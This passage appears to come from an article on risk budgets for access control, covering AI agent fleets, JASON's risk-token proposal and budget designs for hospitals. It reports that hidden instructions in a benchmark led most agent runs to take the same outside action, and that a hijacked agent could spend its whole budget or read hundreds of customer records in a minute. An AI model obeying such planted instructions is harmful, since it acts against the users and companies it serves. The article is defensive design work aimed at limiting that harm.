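Shared failures are quite plausible, since the agents may read the same documents and use the same AI model. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) examined 35 hidden instructions from a public benchmark. At least 20 agent runs had encountered each instruction while working on different tasks. On average, an instruction led 84% of the runs that encountered it to take the same kind of outside action.

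Mohammadi also simulated 50 purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that would accept up to $250,000 a day in losses it couldn't recover. When a price alert made buying look sensible to all the agents at once, every order passed its own check, but the fleet exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that amount. A fleet of ten agents stayed within the limit, while a fleet of a thousand reached 48 times the limit.

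### Treating access as a budget

An organisation can instead decide how much risk it will accept in total, then let people and agents draw on that amount. JASON, a scientific advisory panel, proposed doing this with risk tokens in a 2004 report on military secrets. According to The Washington Times (2004), JASON found that frustrated military personnel often bypassed the secrecy rules, and that the system had no "knob" for trading security against operational needs.

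Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) describes a proposal for the country to decide how many secret documents it could accept losing each year. The number had to be above zero because every operation carries some risk. The country would then share information until the risk reached its "tolerable maximum (but no higher)". This would base access on how much loss an organisation can tolerate, whereas least privilege bases it on what a task needs. Secrecy News notes that the panel didn't examine the bureaucratic interests that would obstruct the proposal.

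One JASON token would cover the risk of an average person with Secret clearance viewing one document on a screen for one day. A paper copy would require more tokens because it is easier to lose or pass on.

Cheng and colleagues developed this into a system that works something like a credit card. It allows low-risk requests for free and refuses very risky ones. For anything in between, it charges the amount by which the risk exceeds the free level. If requests are free up to a risk of 10 and refused above 50, a request with a risk of 18 costs 8 units. Managers would periodically compare each employee's results with the risk spent and adjust the credit limit. Employees might also trade risk units, so that the units went to whoever expected to gain most from them.

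Salim and colleagues applied budgets to role-based access control, the common system in which permissions come with a job role. They wanted to fix a problem that researchers had found at eight Norwegian hospitals, where staff could override a refusal if they decided they needed a record. Overrides made up 17% of all record accesses, far too many for anyone to audit.

In one design, every access uses up part of an employee's budget. A task within the employee's role uses the base amount, and a task outside it is still allowed but uses several times as much. For example, an intern has 200 units a week, and a task outside the intern's role uses 35 units instead of 7. The intern can do it in an emergency, but no more than five times that week.

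An employee's starting budget is the sum, over all tasks, of each task's price multiplied by how often the employee should need it. The system then multiplies this total by 1 − β, where β is the estimated probability that the employee is malicious. This automatically reduces a suspect's budget, but a wrong estimate could leave an innocent nurse unable to work.

A company might count each customer record that Priya's support agent opens as 1 unit. If she handles about 300 cases a week, it could give the agent a weekly budget of 350 units. An agent following a hidden instruction to read every customer's record could then open at most 350 that week, even if Priya had permission to open them all. Surapani and colleagues found that agent systems lacked this kind of cumulative limit. If 200 units were left over every week, the budget would be too large.

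Several designs from 2026 give agents budgets. Elastic least privilege deducts from an agent's budget for holding extra permissions, while *Insuring Every Action* (2026) prices each action much as an insurer prices a risk. Mohammadi's system charges for the loss that would probably remain after the company tried to undo an action. It uses a pessimistic estimate, which the real loss should exceed only about one time in twenty. In the purchasing simulation, the estimate was 52% of an order's value, so a $20,000 order used $10,400 of the $250,000 budget, and 24 such orders would nearly exhaust it.

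With correct prices, the fleet stayed within the limit in every run. All ordinary orders before the price alert went through, but only 14% of orders during the rush did. Once the budget was used up, even routine purchases had to wait for it to refill. Letting an approver grant a limited number of exceptions restored 93% of the later orders, but added $75,000 in risk that someone had knowingly accepted.

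### Objections to risk budgets

Somebody has to set the prices, and mistakes can be dangerous. When Mohammadi halved the correct prices, the fleet exceeded its limit in 32% of runs without any warning. When prices were four times too high, only 5% of the proposed spending went ahead. That would seriously disrupt work, but staff would quickly notice and complain, so starting with high prices is safer. Correct prices can also become wrong in a crisis. When the simulated company recovered only 25% of an order's value instead of the usual 75%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the budget still appeared to be under control.

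The right size for the budget is also uncertain. *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control* notes that earlier research focused on how to add budgets to access control and did not establish whether there was a best amount to allocate. In the purchasing simulation, doubling the budget let more of the rush through, but losses exceeded the company's limit in up to 33% of runs.

Salim and colleagues worry that staff might try to save units by avoiding records they need, or rush to spend their remaining units before the budget expires. They hadn't tested the system on real employees. Visible prices may also make staff curious, for example if a celebrity's medical record costs more than other patients' records.

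Parkinson and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent could spend the whole budget and block legitimate work. They classify this as an availability problem rather than a safety failure, although in a hospital it could quickly become a safety failure too.

A budget also doesn't prevent harm that happens before it runs out. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* warns that with risk-based access in general, a malicious user may do damage before anyone responds. Priya's 350 units are enough for a week's work, but an attacker could use them to steal 350 customers' details in a minute.

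Budgets therefore suit actions that a platform can count and that are tolerable in small numbers, such as opening records, spending money and sending messages. *RATION* (2026) combines running totals with limits on individual actions. For example, an agent might be limited to three emails per task, all to a specified address. Any action that would be intolerable even once needs a ban or separate approval, however much of the budget remains.

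### What a platform should measure

A platform can replace some of the guesses in the formula with measurements from its own logs. Five are particularly useful.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it helps estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unused permissions | The share that nobody used in a year, with permissions to delete or send listed separately | How large a loss could be |
| Wrongly refused actions | Legitimate actions refused, divided by all legitimate actions attempted | Work lost to controls |
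| Waiting time | The median and the slowest tenth, from request to working access | The cost of controls |
| Exceptions granted | The share of accesses that needed an override, and how many were repeats | How well the rules fit the work |
| Time to revoke | The time from the order to stop until the last action that succeeds | The loss after somebody notices a problem |

A company may have too many unused permissions to review, so it should rank them by severity and start with those that could cause permanent harm. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more access than they needed.

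Logs record refusals but not whether they were mistakes, so somebody has to check a sample. If a platform refuses 1,000 actions in a month, and 30 of a random 100 were legitimate, it probably made about 300 wrong refusals. If it also allowed 29,700 legitimate actions, its wrong-refusal rate is about 1% (300 of 30,000 legitimate actions).

Measures of waiting time should include requests that employees abandoned. If the platform records only completed approvals, the figures leave out anyone who gives up after three weeks. The company also shouldn't count every hour of waiting as an hour of lost pay, because most people can do something else in the meantime.

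If staff repeatedly need the same exception, the rule probably needs changing. Very few exceptions can also be a sign of a problem, because staff may have stopped asking and started using another tool.

A drill is the best way to measure how quickly revocation takes effect. The security team can give a harmless test program a credential, revoke the credential while the program is running, and record the last request that works. If an agent reads 20 records a second, a 60-second delay in revocation exposes another 1,200 records.

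A company can't work out the chance of a serious incident from any of these measures. But near misses, such as a forbidden transfer that only the last check stopped, can show which risks deserve a higher estimate. The value of faster access is easier to test. A company could give sandboxes to randomly chosen teams for a quarter and compare how many useful experiments they finish with how many teams under central review finish. In the invented example, if sandboxes allowed 75 experiments instead of 90, their net value would fall to $110,000, and central review would be the better choice.
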